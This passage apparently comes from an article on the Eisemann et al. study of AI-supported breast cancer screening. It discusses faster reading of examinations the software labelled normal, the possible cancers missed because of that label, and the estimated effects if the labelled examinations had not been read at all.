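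Radiologists also read the labelled examinations faster, in a median of 16 seconds. Most of these images were probably easier to read, and the researchers could not measure reading times without the software, so it is unknown how much of the speed came from the label.

Even if the label accounted for all 16 missing cancers, the loss would be 0.06 per 1,000 women screened, far less than the 0.8 per 1,000 found after alerts. But both figures cover only cancers found at screening, because the paper has no data on interval cancers or the next screening round.

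Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the labelled examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, with 15% fewer recalls and 56.7% fewer examinations for radiologists to read. The 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the label, 1.2% of the group's total, would have been missed. To find those 20 cancers, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women, or about 95 per cancer, compared with about six per cancer in the other examinations.
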